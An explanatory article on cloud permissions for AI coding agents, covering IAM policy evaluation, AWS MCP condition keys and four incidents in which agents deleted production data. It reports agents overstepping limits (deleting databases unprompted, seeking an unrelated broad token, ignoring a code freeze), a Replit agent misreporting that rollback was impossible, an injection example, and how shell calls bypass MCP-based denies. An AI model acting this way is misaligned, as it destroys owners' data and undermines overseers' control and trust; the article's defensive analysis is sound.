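# Permissions and guardrails for AI agents that call cloud infrastructure APIs

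## What happens when an AI agent calls a cloud API?

Cloud infrastructure consists of servers, databases, file storage and the networks between them, which companies rent instead of owning. They rent it from a provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft or Railway. Customers control it remotely by sending requests to the provider's application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands for creating, changing and deleting resources. A single request can start a server or destroy a database.

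People send cloud API requests themselves or through scripts, and AI agents now send them too. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a developer types that the test site is broken, and the model works out which commands might fix it. Permissions and guardrails limit what the agent can then do to the company's systems. Permissions are the operations that the provider will accept from the agent, and guardrails are limits outside the model that the agent cannot remove on its own.

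A fictional team runs an online shop on AWS. Its production system, which customers use, keeps its files in a storage container called `shop-production`. Its staging system, a copy for testing changes, uses `shop-staging`. Both containers are in the same AWS account. When the staging checkout stops working, a developer asks the coding agent on her laptop to fix it.

### From the task to the request

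The agent program passes the developer's message to the model with a list of tools. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. When the MCP project released the current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools to agents and passes their calls on to an API. In *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP standard that covers this exchange, the agent program first asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, usually with a plain-language description, and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the agent program sends the call, and the server carries it out and returns a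 result. The model reads the result and picks again. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this loop to define the whole field as models that act on a user's behalf by calling tools repeatedly.

In the staging repair, the model might list the files in `shop-staging`, read an error log, find a corrupted cache file and decide to delete it. If the deletion fails, the error comes back as text. The standard recommends that agent programs show such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. A refusal from the provider therefore ends only that request, and the model may continue the task by trying another way to achieve the same result.

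An agent may not need MCP to call a cloud API. Coding agents usually have a shell, a tool that runs any command on the developer's machine. AWS points out in a post on its security blog that an agent can use the shell to run AWS's command-line program and reach the API directly.

On either route, the request needs a credential, the secret or signed token that proves to the provider who is calling. The tool attaches the credential, so the model doesn't need to see it. On a laptop, the credential comes from the developer's local settings, so the developer chooses whose identity the agent uses, often without much thought. An agent on a hosting service gets a role, a named set of permissions that its operator chose when setting up the service. The agent in the staging repair uses the developer's own role, `DeveloperRole`.

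### What the provider sees

When the request arrives, the provider makes two checks before the file can be deleted. The first is authentication, which matches the credential to a principal, the identity making the request. The second is authorization, which determines whether that principal is allowed to take the requested action. AWS's *How IAM works* describes how its identity and access management system (IAM) handles both checks, using the principals and policies it stores. Policies are written rules that allow or deny actions. If the request passes, the storage service deletes the file, and AWS can record the call in CloudTrail, its logging service.

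For the authorization check, AWS gathers what it knows into a "request context". Adapted from the layout in AWS's *Processing the request context*, the context for the staging repair would look roughly like this:

```
Principal:  DeveloperRole, session "dev-laptop"
Action:     s3:DeleteObject
Resource:   shop-staging/checkout-cache.json
Context:    source IP address      203.0.113.20
            user agent             aws-cli
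            time                   09:41 UTC
            multi-factor sign-in   true
            tag on principal       team = shop
```

(S3 is AWS's file storage service. The user agent is a short label in which the calling software names itself.)

Every line describes the caller, the command or the target. None includes the developer's instruction, the log that the model had just read or its reason for choosing deletion. The provider also cannot tell whether anyone is watching. The multi-factor line means that somebody confirmed their identity with a second device when the session began, and it also appears on requests that an agent makes during that session, even if the developer has stepped away. The MCP standard recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but this advice is for the makers of agent programs. Any approval happens on the customer's side, and the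 API request looks the same with or without it.

An MCP call carries the name and version of the agent program, but only as far as the MCP server. The cloud API receives only what that server puts into its own request. AWS acknowledges that its policies cannot distinguish an agent's action from a person's when both use the same role, unless the request carries an added marker. It has begun adding such markers to calls that pass through the MCP servers it operates. For a call from the shell, the log of the staging repair would contain `DeveloperRole`, an address and a time. To learn why the file was removed, the team would need whatever transcript the agent program kept.

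### How the provider decides

Policy evaluation is mechanical, and three rules cover most of it. AWS denies every request by default. A statement that allows the action opens access. A statement that denies the action overrides every allow, wherever the allow stands. Suppose the team attaches this policy to `DeveloperRole`:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
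      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-*/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-production/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the role read and delete files in any container whose name begins with `shop-`. The second forbids deletion in production. Assuming that no other policy applies, four requests come out as follows:

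| Request | Allow matches | Deny matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in `shop-production` | yes | no | allowed |
| Delete a file in `shop-staging` | yes | no | allowed |
| Delete a file in `shop-production` | yes | yes | denied |
| Delete the container `shop-staging` itself | no | no | denied |

Deleting the container fails only because no policy allows it, which AWS calls an implicit deny. A colleague who later attaches a broader policy to the role can allow the deletion without noticing. Deleting a production file fails because of an explicit deny, which overrides any policy that allows the action. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives the example of a principal explicitly denied access to security reports, whose requests still fail after someone adds a policy granting access. Roles tend to collect permissions as agents acquire new tools, so an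 explicit deny is safer for anything that must never happen.

AWS's enforcement code first searches all applicable policies for a matching deny and refuses the request if it finds one (AWS, 2025). Otherwise, it looks for a matching allow. Some policies, such as those a company sets across all its accounts, grant no access themselves but limit what other policies can allow, so the request must fall within those limits too. The root user, the login that created the account, is an exception to the rule of no access by default, because AWS gives it full access from the start.

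A statement can also include a condition. In one of AWS's examples, a principal may create a certain storage container only if the container's department tag is 123. A request with the tag 321, or with no tag, does not match. Conditions work the same way in denials, so a deny that applies only when a particular tag is present does not block untagged requests.

None of this depends on why the call was made. Without the second statement in the team's policy, a request to delete a production file would succeed whether the developer asked for the deletion, the model confused the two containers, or a stranger persuaded the model to make the request.

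### How a stranger can steer the agent

The last of those possibilities is prompt injection, hostile text that the model obeys as an instruction. Suppose the staging shop is open to the internet, and an outsider types into its delivery-notes field that any maintenance program must first empty `shop-production`. The note ends up in the error log. The agent reads the log, as it reasonably would to diagnose a failed checkout, and the outsider's sentence enters the model's input alongside the developer's request. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never had access to the agent.

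SQL injection is a similar problem, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programs can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for instructions. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by marking outside text as data or training the model to discount commands in it, but neither method creates a boundary between instructions and data.

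Another difficulty is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working. Tool descriptions, for example, are outside text that tells the model what to do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue in a software project, finds that the issue depends on another, and summarises both. A filter that stopped the agent from adjusting its task to what it reads would prevent this too. They also note that a model that refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests still leaves one per cent for an attacker to find.

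An outsider who tricks the staging agent can do more damage than one who gets odd text out of a chatbot, because the agent's credential gives them the use of `DeveloperRole`. This is a case of the confused deputy, a program that someone manipulates into using its privileges for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) draws the idea from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

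No part of the system had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records. The staging agent is in the same position as the compiler. AWS checks whether `DeveloperRole` may delete the file, and that check doesn't take into account that the idea came from a delivery note.

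David C thinks the older kind of deputy can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to directly use every tool the agent has, and to put the limits in ordinary, predictable software outside the model. He also likes a rule of thumb from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. An agent reading delivery notes would then have only the rights of an anonymous shopper. The rule is attractive, but it would stop the staging agent from repairing anything once it had opened the log.

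### Whether this is a new problem

An agent can do the same harm without any attacker. AWS's list of failures includes a clean-up agent that mistakes production data for temporary files, and one that deletes storage to save money after wrongly concluding that it is not in use. PocketOS, a software company, lost data when an agent deleted it unprompted.

AWS argues from such cases that customers should set an agent's permissions by its scope of impact, meaning everything the agent could damage if it used every permission it holds. Developers commonly give an agent an existing role, often their own administrator role. That role may permit every storage operation because the person who holds it recognises production data and thinks before deleting it. The agent gets the permissions without the judgement, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds. Conventional programs have no judgement either,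 but a reviewer can read their code, list the calls they make and grant only those. An agent's code lists the tools available to it, but a reviewer can't predict from the code how the agent will use them.

A counterargument is that companies have been handing out over-broad credentials for decades. Service accounts, which are identities for programs instead of people, often have far more access than they need. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) treats giving an agent a shared key in a configuration file as the same mistake, made worse by autonomy and speed, and argues that existing tools for managing privileged access can deal with it. Okta sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Amazon made a similar argument about an outage of its own. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent,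 had chosen to delete and recreate an environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputed the account and blamed a misconfigured role, an error that it said could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. That explanation is somewhat at odds with AWS's warning that agents make such roles more dangerous.

The sceptics are right about the mechanism. Policy evaluation works the same way for every kind of caller, and a narrower role would have protected `shop-production` from a careless script as well as from an agent. The established remedy is still least privilege, which means giving a principal only the permissions its task needs. But ignoring it is riskier with agents. A conventional program may hold a delete permission for years without using it because none of its code calls for deletion, whereas an agent with a suitable tool could use the same permission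 after a single misreading.

Least privilege has also become harder to work out. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app's developer can declare its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, while an agent's task isn't known until a user types it. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on a single issue in a project tracker. The right permissions would cover only commenting on that issue, and they would no longer fit the user's next request. The staging repair is harder still, because neither the agent nor the developer knew that the job would involve deleting a file until the agent had read the log.

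## What has gone wrong when agents held cloud credentials?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, four incidents became public in which an agent deleted, or reportedly deleted, a live system using access the system accepted as valid. No attacker appears in any of the accounts. Each incident had several causes, and it helps to separate four of them: what the agent chose to do, what its credential allowed, how the API handled the request, and where the backups were stored.

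### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database that PocketOS kept on Railway. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted a long account on X the next day, and Railway answered within days, so both companies' accounts are public. Some reports, such as Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), give the date as "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

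According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. It was doing routine work in staging when it met a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage in which Railway keeps a service's data, and went looking for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request, which came down to this:

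```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Neither he nor Railway explains how an agent working in staging came to send the ID of a production volume.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

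Crane blames Cursor for advertising protections against destructive commands that did not work, but he thinks Railway's failures were arguably worse. His main complaint is that "every token is effectively root", meaning that any Railway token can do anything. Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but this token was the broadest kind, valid for the whole account. He concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed.

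Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed. However, he says where the workspace and project tokens work, but not which operations they permit. PocketOS needed a token to manage domains, presumably those of its live service. A token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete the production volume, so Crane's complaint is still partly valid.

They agree that a customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But Abdelwahab later explained that the API had always carried out whatever an authenticated caller asked, and that customers' deployment scripts relied on this. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour window.

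Crane concluded that the backups had been deleted with the data, citing a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say whether backups configured by customers would have survived. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up their own. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover anything from its own infrastructure.

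The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Cooper restored the data from the disaster backups on Sunday evening, within an hour of stepping in, and that a three-month gap remains. But Abdelwahab stated that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls the recovery apparently complete and reproduces a relieved post by Crane. The reported gap seems to reflect the situation on Saturday, when PocketOS had only the old backup.

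### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application on Replit when he found that Replit's agent had emptied the application's database. He began posting about it on 18 July 2025. Replit is an online service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. It also hosts the finished application, so one company supplied both the agent and the database.

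SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. This may not be an independent count, because the figures match those in the agent's reply to Lemkin, which PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* (2025) quotes.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation with the model. SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent could still write to the database after the warnings. Replit also used a single database for development and production at the time, which Lemkin's team had not realised, so an agent that needed to change test data could change or delete the real records.

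The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database because it had destroyed every version. The Stack (2025) quotes a description of Replit's rollback function that includes database changes, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may be why it made this mistake. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

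Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began separating development and production databases that weekend. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses its own.

### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

The AWS interruption is the hardest of the four to reconstruct. The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees for its report that Kiro had deleted and recreated an environment, and Amazon did not say in its reply what the agent did. Amazon also disputes the importance of the event, saying that only Cost Explorer, a service for analysing AWS bills, went down, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and points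 out that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless its user configures it otherwise.

The two versions conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that in this case it had its operator's permissions, which human error had made broader than expected. A misconfigured role can explain why AWS accepted the deletion, but not why the agent attempted it.

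The number of incidents is also in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes an AWS employee who described at least two production outages after engineers let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false, but it has made peer review mandatory for production access.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

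Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a provider of online data engineering courses, described losing its course platform in a newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which worked through Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform runs as if it has built nothing, and if someone gives it the wrong file, it acts on the wrong resources.

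Grigorev wanted to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the course platform. He overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, and put both under one Terraform setup. On the evening of Thursday 26 February 2026 he started the deployment from a new computer, having left the state file on the old one. The rest followed in about an hour:

1. Terraform found no state file and began to create a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
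2. He told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line program and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev missed this.
4. The agent announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the state file, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

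The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic snapshots of two and a half years of coursework. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill. Support staff found a snapshot that his console did not show. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

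Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left a file missing. The missing file by itself only led to duplicates. The production system was safe until the file was restored and the agent used it.

### Which change would have prevented the loss

| Case | Agent's decision | Credential's scope | API's behaviour | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Delete a volume to clear a credential error | The whole Railway account | Immediate deletion, no confirmation | Unavailable in the dashboard; offsite copy survived |
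| Replit | Run a destructive command during a freeze | A database shared by development and production | No enforcement of the freeze | Rollback worked, though the agent denied it |
| AWS | Reportedly delete and recreate an environment | The operator's role, wider than intended | Not public | Not public; no reports of lost data |
| DataTalks.Club | Load an old state file and destroy what it listed | Every resource of the live platform | Deleted database and snapshots as asked | Snapshots vanished with the database; AWS had a hidden copy |

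Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay on deletions. Applying it to API calls would have given PocketOS enough time to stop the deletion, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The delay would also have worked whichever token the agent had found, whereas a policy of narrow tokens fails if someone leaves one broad token in a forgotten file.

Separate test and production databases would have saved Lemkin's records, because the agent's command would then have destroyed only test data. At AWS, a correctly limited role would most likely have helped, whether or not Kiro made the deletion, because by either account the existing role allowed an action it should have blocked.

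Grigorev's case is less clear-cut. The agent had proposed a separate setup for the new website, which would have kept the course platform out of reach. Carefully checking what `terraform destroy` was about to remove would also have protected the platform. The simplest safeguard was probably deletion protection, an AWS setting that prevents a database from being deleted until someone turns the setting off. The platform would still have gone down because its network and servers were lost, but Grigorev rebuilt those fairly quickly, and the data would have stayed in place. He turned the setting on afterwards, but notes that it can be turned off from the command line, so an agent with enough permissions could do that too.

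All of these changes are made outside the model. A better decision by the agent would also have prevented at least three of the losses, but the people involved had already tried to get the agent to decide well. Crane was paying for a flagship model and had written safety rules into his project, and Lemkin had repeated his instructions eleven times. Crane, whose advice is much the same as David C's, wants the limits in the API and the token system. Human supervision did not reliably help either. Grigorev was following the agent's work and read its proposal before the command ran. He would probably have approved a prompt that merely repeated the proposal.

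In all three database cases, the data survived in a copy that the owner either could not see or had been told was gone. Crane and Grigorev recovered their data because their providers had kept hidden copies and staff searched for them, which neither customer had planned for. Grigorev now has a fresh copy of his database restored and tested every night, and keeps other backups that Terraform does not manage.

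### How far the evidence goes

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a confession, but the model generated the reply from a conversation that would have included its rules and its earlier commands. Such a reply can correctly list what happened, but it doesn't establish why the model chose to delete the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

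The confession is also doubtful because the rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and SaaStr repeats the word, in quotation marks, when it explains the deletion. Lemkin could test the same agent's claim about the rollback, which was wrong, but nobody can test whether it panicked. The request to Railway is much firmer evidence because Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce it.

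Most of the people and companies describing these incidents have something at stake. Crane wrote during the crisis, after contacting lawyers, and wanted Railway to act. After discussing the incident, Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own agent and MCP server. Amazon sells Kiro. Grigorev blames himself, which makes his account easier to trust, though AWS has not published its side. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about PocketOS when it reported the recovery.

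Errors also persist in the databases that collect such incidents. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which is labeled as AI-generated, reports significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. Damage estimates based on records like this will be too high.

The biggest gap in these sources is the total number of actions agents take with cloud credentials. Without it, the four cases can't give a failure rate per action or show whether agents delete production systems more often than engineers do. The sample is also skewed toward failures that people publicize. A founder who loses everything in nine seconds writes a post that thousands of people share, while a team that restores a table from last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone. A large company may have good reasons to keep an incident private.

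## Can a provider tell an agent's request from a person's?

A provider would have to recognise agents' requests before it could count what agents do with cloud credentials. During the staging repair, AWS could identify the caller only as `DeveloperRole`, which the developer also uses when no agent is running. AWS can recognise some agents' requests because it marks calls made through its own MCP servers. Customers can write policies that test for this mark, so a role can have stricter rules when an agent uses it than when a person does.

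### How AWS marks a call

AWS previewed four MCP servers at its re:Invent conference in 2025. The most general, the AWS MCP Server, gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS APIs. The others each serve one product, such as EKS, which runs applications on clusters of servers. In March 2026, AWS described two condition keys (facts about a request that a policy can test) for calls through these servers.

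- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when the request came through any MCP server that AWS runs.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds the name of that server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` or `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

If the staging agent deletes its cache file through the AWS MCP Server, the call goes through these steps:

1. The agent program signs the tool call with the developer's credential and sends it to the server.
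2. The server checks the signature.
3. The server adds both keys and forwards the request to the storage service, still in the name of `DeveloperRole`.
4. The storage service evaluates the role's policies, with the two keys now in the request context.

The third step uses a general AWS mechanism, described in AWS's *Forward access sessions*. When a service needs another service to finish a job, it can pass on the caller's identity, permissions and session details along with its own identity. The second service then checks the original caller's permissions again, so an agent gains no permissions by going through the MCP server.

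The caller cannot forge the keys because AWS adds them inside its own systems, after the caller's message reaches the MCP server. AWS warns, however, that callers can set the user agent label in a request to any value, so customers shouldn't rely on it to block access.

### Letting the developer delete but not her agent

Suppose the shop team wants the developer to be able to delete staging files and her agent to be unable to, although both use `DeveloperRole`. This policy does that for calls through AWS's servers:

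```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-staging/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-*/*",
      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

When the developer deletes a file from her terminal, the first statement matches and the second doesn't, so AWS allows it. When the agent tries the same deletion through the AWS MCP Server, both statements match. The deny overrides the allow, so the agent can't delete the file, though it can still read it.

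AWS's published version of this policy allows only reading and listing, so on its own it would stop the developer, as well as the agent, from deleting. A team that copies it needs another policy that lets the developer delete.

The keys matter most for AWS-managed servers, because customers cannot change those servers' code to narrow the credential that passes through. InfoQ's *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance* quotes an engineer whose main concern is that the server has no gateway for restricting particular operations. Customers can restrict them only through IAM policies.

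A company can also block every request made through AWS's MCP servers. AWS gives an example of a rule that applies to all of a company's accounts and denies every action when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. Such a rule became more important when AWS announced in March that it would soon stop requiring a separate permission to use the servers. Without that requirement, a company can't keep agents off them by withholding the permission.

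A third key with a similar name, `aws:IsMcpServiceAction`, applies to the MCP service's own actions, not to the calls it makes to other services. A deny rule for file deletion that tested this key would never take effect.

### The missing-key trap

AWS doesn't include every condition key in every request. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, when a key is absent, an ordinary comparison is false and a negated one is true. A request with no key for the MCP server therefore meets the condition "the server is not `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`".

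AWS's March post contains a policy with this problem. Its stated purpose is to allow EKS operations through the EKS MCP server but not through the more general AWS MCP Server. One statement allows the operations if the key names the EKS server. Another denies them under this condition:

```json
"StringNotEquals": { "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com" }
```

When an engineer manages a cluster from her own terminal, her request doesn't include the key. This makes the negated comparison true, so the deny rule written for agents blocks her, and no other policy can override it.

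In April, AWS published the example again with a second test in the deny:

```json
"Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" },
"StringNotEquals": { "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com" }
```

Both tests must now be true for the deny to apply. IAM's rule for absent keys gives these results:

| Route of an EKS request | March deny | April deny |
|---|---|---|
| EKS MCP server | does not apply | does not apply |
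| AWS MCP Server | applies | applies |
| Direct, from a terminal | applies | does not apply |

The April version still doesn't give the engineer access. Its allow statement covers only requests that include the name of the EKS server, and her direct request doesn't, so she needs another policy that allows it. Under the March version, she would not have had access even with that second policy.

IAM's `IfExists` operators, which are meant for keys that may be absent, would not fix the March policy. They treat an absent key as a match, so `StringNotEqualsIfExists` would still deny the engineer's request. A `Null` test that requires the key to be present would work, as would AWS's correction.

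AWS's reference page for the keys says that `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is false when a principal calls a service directly, but AWS's April post says that the key is absent. A deny that tests for `true` has the same effect either way. But if a team allows deletion only when the key is `false` and AWS leaves the key out, the developer loses her permission to delete. `BoolIfExists` with the value `false` would let her direct calls through in both cases.

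The mistake in the March policy is at least easy to notice, because engineers soon complain when they can't reach their clusters. A deny rule that fails to apply produces no error, so the team may not find out until something has been deleted.

### Marks that customers add themselves

Many MCP servers run on customers' own machines. AWS publishes some of them for customers to install, and customers write others themselves. AWS does not add its two keys to calls from these servers, and recommends session tags instead.

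A program can take on a role by asking AWS for temporary credentials, an operation called `AssumeRole`. This opens a session, and the program can attach tags to it, each consisting of a name and a value. AWS then includes the tags in the context of the requests made with that session's credentials. If the shop ran its own MCP server, the server might open its session like this:

```python
sts.assume_role(
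    RoleArn="arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/ShopToolsRole",
    RoleSessionName="shop-mcp",
    Tags=[{"Key": "AccessType", "Value": "AI"}],
)
```

A policy can then deny deletion when `aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType` equals `AI`. Separately, the server can use the same call to narrow the session's permissions.

AWS reliably carries the tag from one request to the next, but it cannot check that the tag is accurate. The server's code has to add the tag. A new release might drop that code, a colleague might install a second copy of the server without it, or an attacker might alter a library that the server uses. In each case the session has no tag, so the comparison with `AI` is false and the deletion goes ahead. AWS tells customers to make sure that every copy of the server adds the tags and that nobody has modified the code. That is hard to guarantee on a developer's laptop, where an agent with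 a shell may be able to edit the server's files.

If the test is reversed so that every allow statement on `ShopToolsRole` requires the tag, an untagged session can do nothing, and someone will notice the broken server. This works only if people don't use the role themselves.

AWS also offers a more durable label called the source identity. A program sets it when it assumes a role, and nobody can change it afterwards. The label stays in place if the program uses that session to assume another role. A team can configure a role to refuse callers whose source identity isn't on a list, and AWS's example admits only "Saanvi" and "Diego". A team could use a value that names the agent, but that value still comes from whichever program opened the first session.

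### Calls that carry no mark

AWS says its keys and session tags cover only calls through an MCP server. If an agent calls the API by running a shell command or a script it wrote, the request carries neither, so it looks the same as one the developer typed.

This affects the staging repair even if nobody is trying to evade the team's policy. The agent asks the AWS MCP Server to delete the cache file, and the policy blocks the request. The agent may then try the equivalent shell command, which AWS will accept because `DeveloperRole` has permission to delete staging files. AWS recommends removing general-purpose tools such as the shell from agents that can do all their AWS work through MCP. InfoQ reports that the AWS MCP Server can now run Python scripts in an isolated environment, which removes one reason to give an agent a local shell.

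The incidents suggest that unmarked calls are a practical problem. Grigorev's agent used Terraform and AWS's command-line program, so a deny rule based on the MCP keys would not have stopped the loss of his course platform. The agent at PocketOS also sent its deletion request directly to Railway's API.

A mark may also be lost between services. Pico argues in *AWS marked the agent traffic* that a marked call can start another service, which then acts under its own role and without the MCP keys. The article promotes AgentLair, a product for monitoring agents, so Pico has a reason to emphasise gaps in AWS's controls.

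AWS's documentation suggests that the MCP keys are absent when a different service makes a later request under its own role, though it doesn't state this directly. AWS defines the keys for requests that an MCP server makes on a principal's behalf, and the later request doesn't fit that definition. AWS does state that its older key for calls between services, `aws:CalledVia`, is absent when a service uses its own role.

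The team's deny would fail here even if the request still carried the mark. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that once a program has assumed a role, AWS no longer evaluates the policies attached to the credential used to assume it. The team's deny is attached to `DeveloperRole`, so it would not apply to a service acting under another role.

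Pico's remedy is to add a second deny, without the MCP condition, to the other service's role. This would protect the files, but it would also stop the service from deleting them when a person started the job. The team could instead block marked calls from starting such services, if the agent doesn't need them.

The documentation also does not make clear whether the mark is present when the second service acts with the caller's permissions instead of its own role. AWS's list of the keys it fills in for these forwarded requests does not include the two MCP keys, but the list may be older than the keys. A customer who depends on the mark in a longer chain of services would have to test whether it is still there.

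### What a missing mark proves

An unmarked request under `DeveloperRole` could come from the developer, an agent in her shell, or a script she scheduled months ago, so a missing mark isn't evidence that a person acted. A rule meant to stop agents from deleting resources blocks only the deletion calls that arrive by the route that adds the mark.

The presence of the mark is more informative than its absence, but it also shows only how the request reached AWS. The developer may have dictated the exact deletion to her agent and approved the tool call before it ran, and AWS would mark that request the same way as one the model thought of by itself. AWS somewhat overstates what the keys can establish when it presents them as a way to separate AI-driven actions from human-initiated ones.

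The deny is still worth having because it takes only one policy statement, needs no change to the agent, and catches mistakes by agents that stay on the MCP route. But it doesn't reduce the worst case, because an agent with a shell and the developer's credential can still delete anything that `DeveloperRole` can.

### Requiring proof of a person

A team can refuse dangerous actions unless the request carries recent proof that a person was present, rather than refusing them only when the request is marked as coming from an agent. A call from a shell with neither the mark nor the proof would then fail by default.

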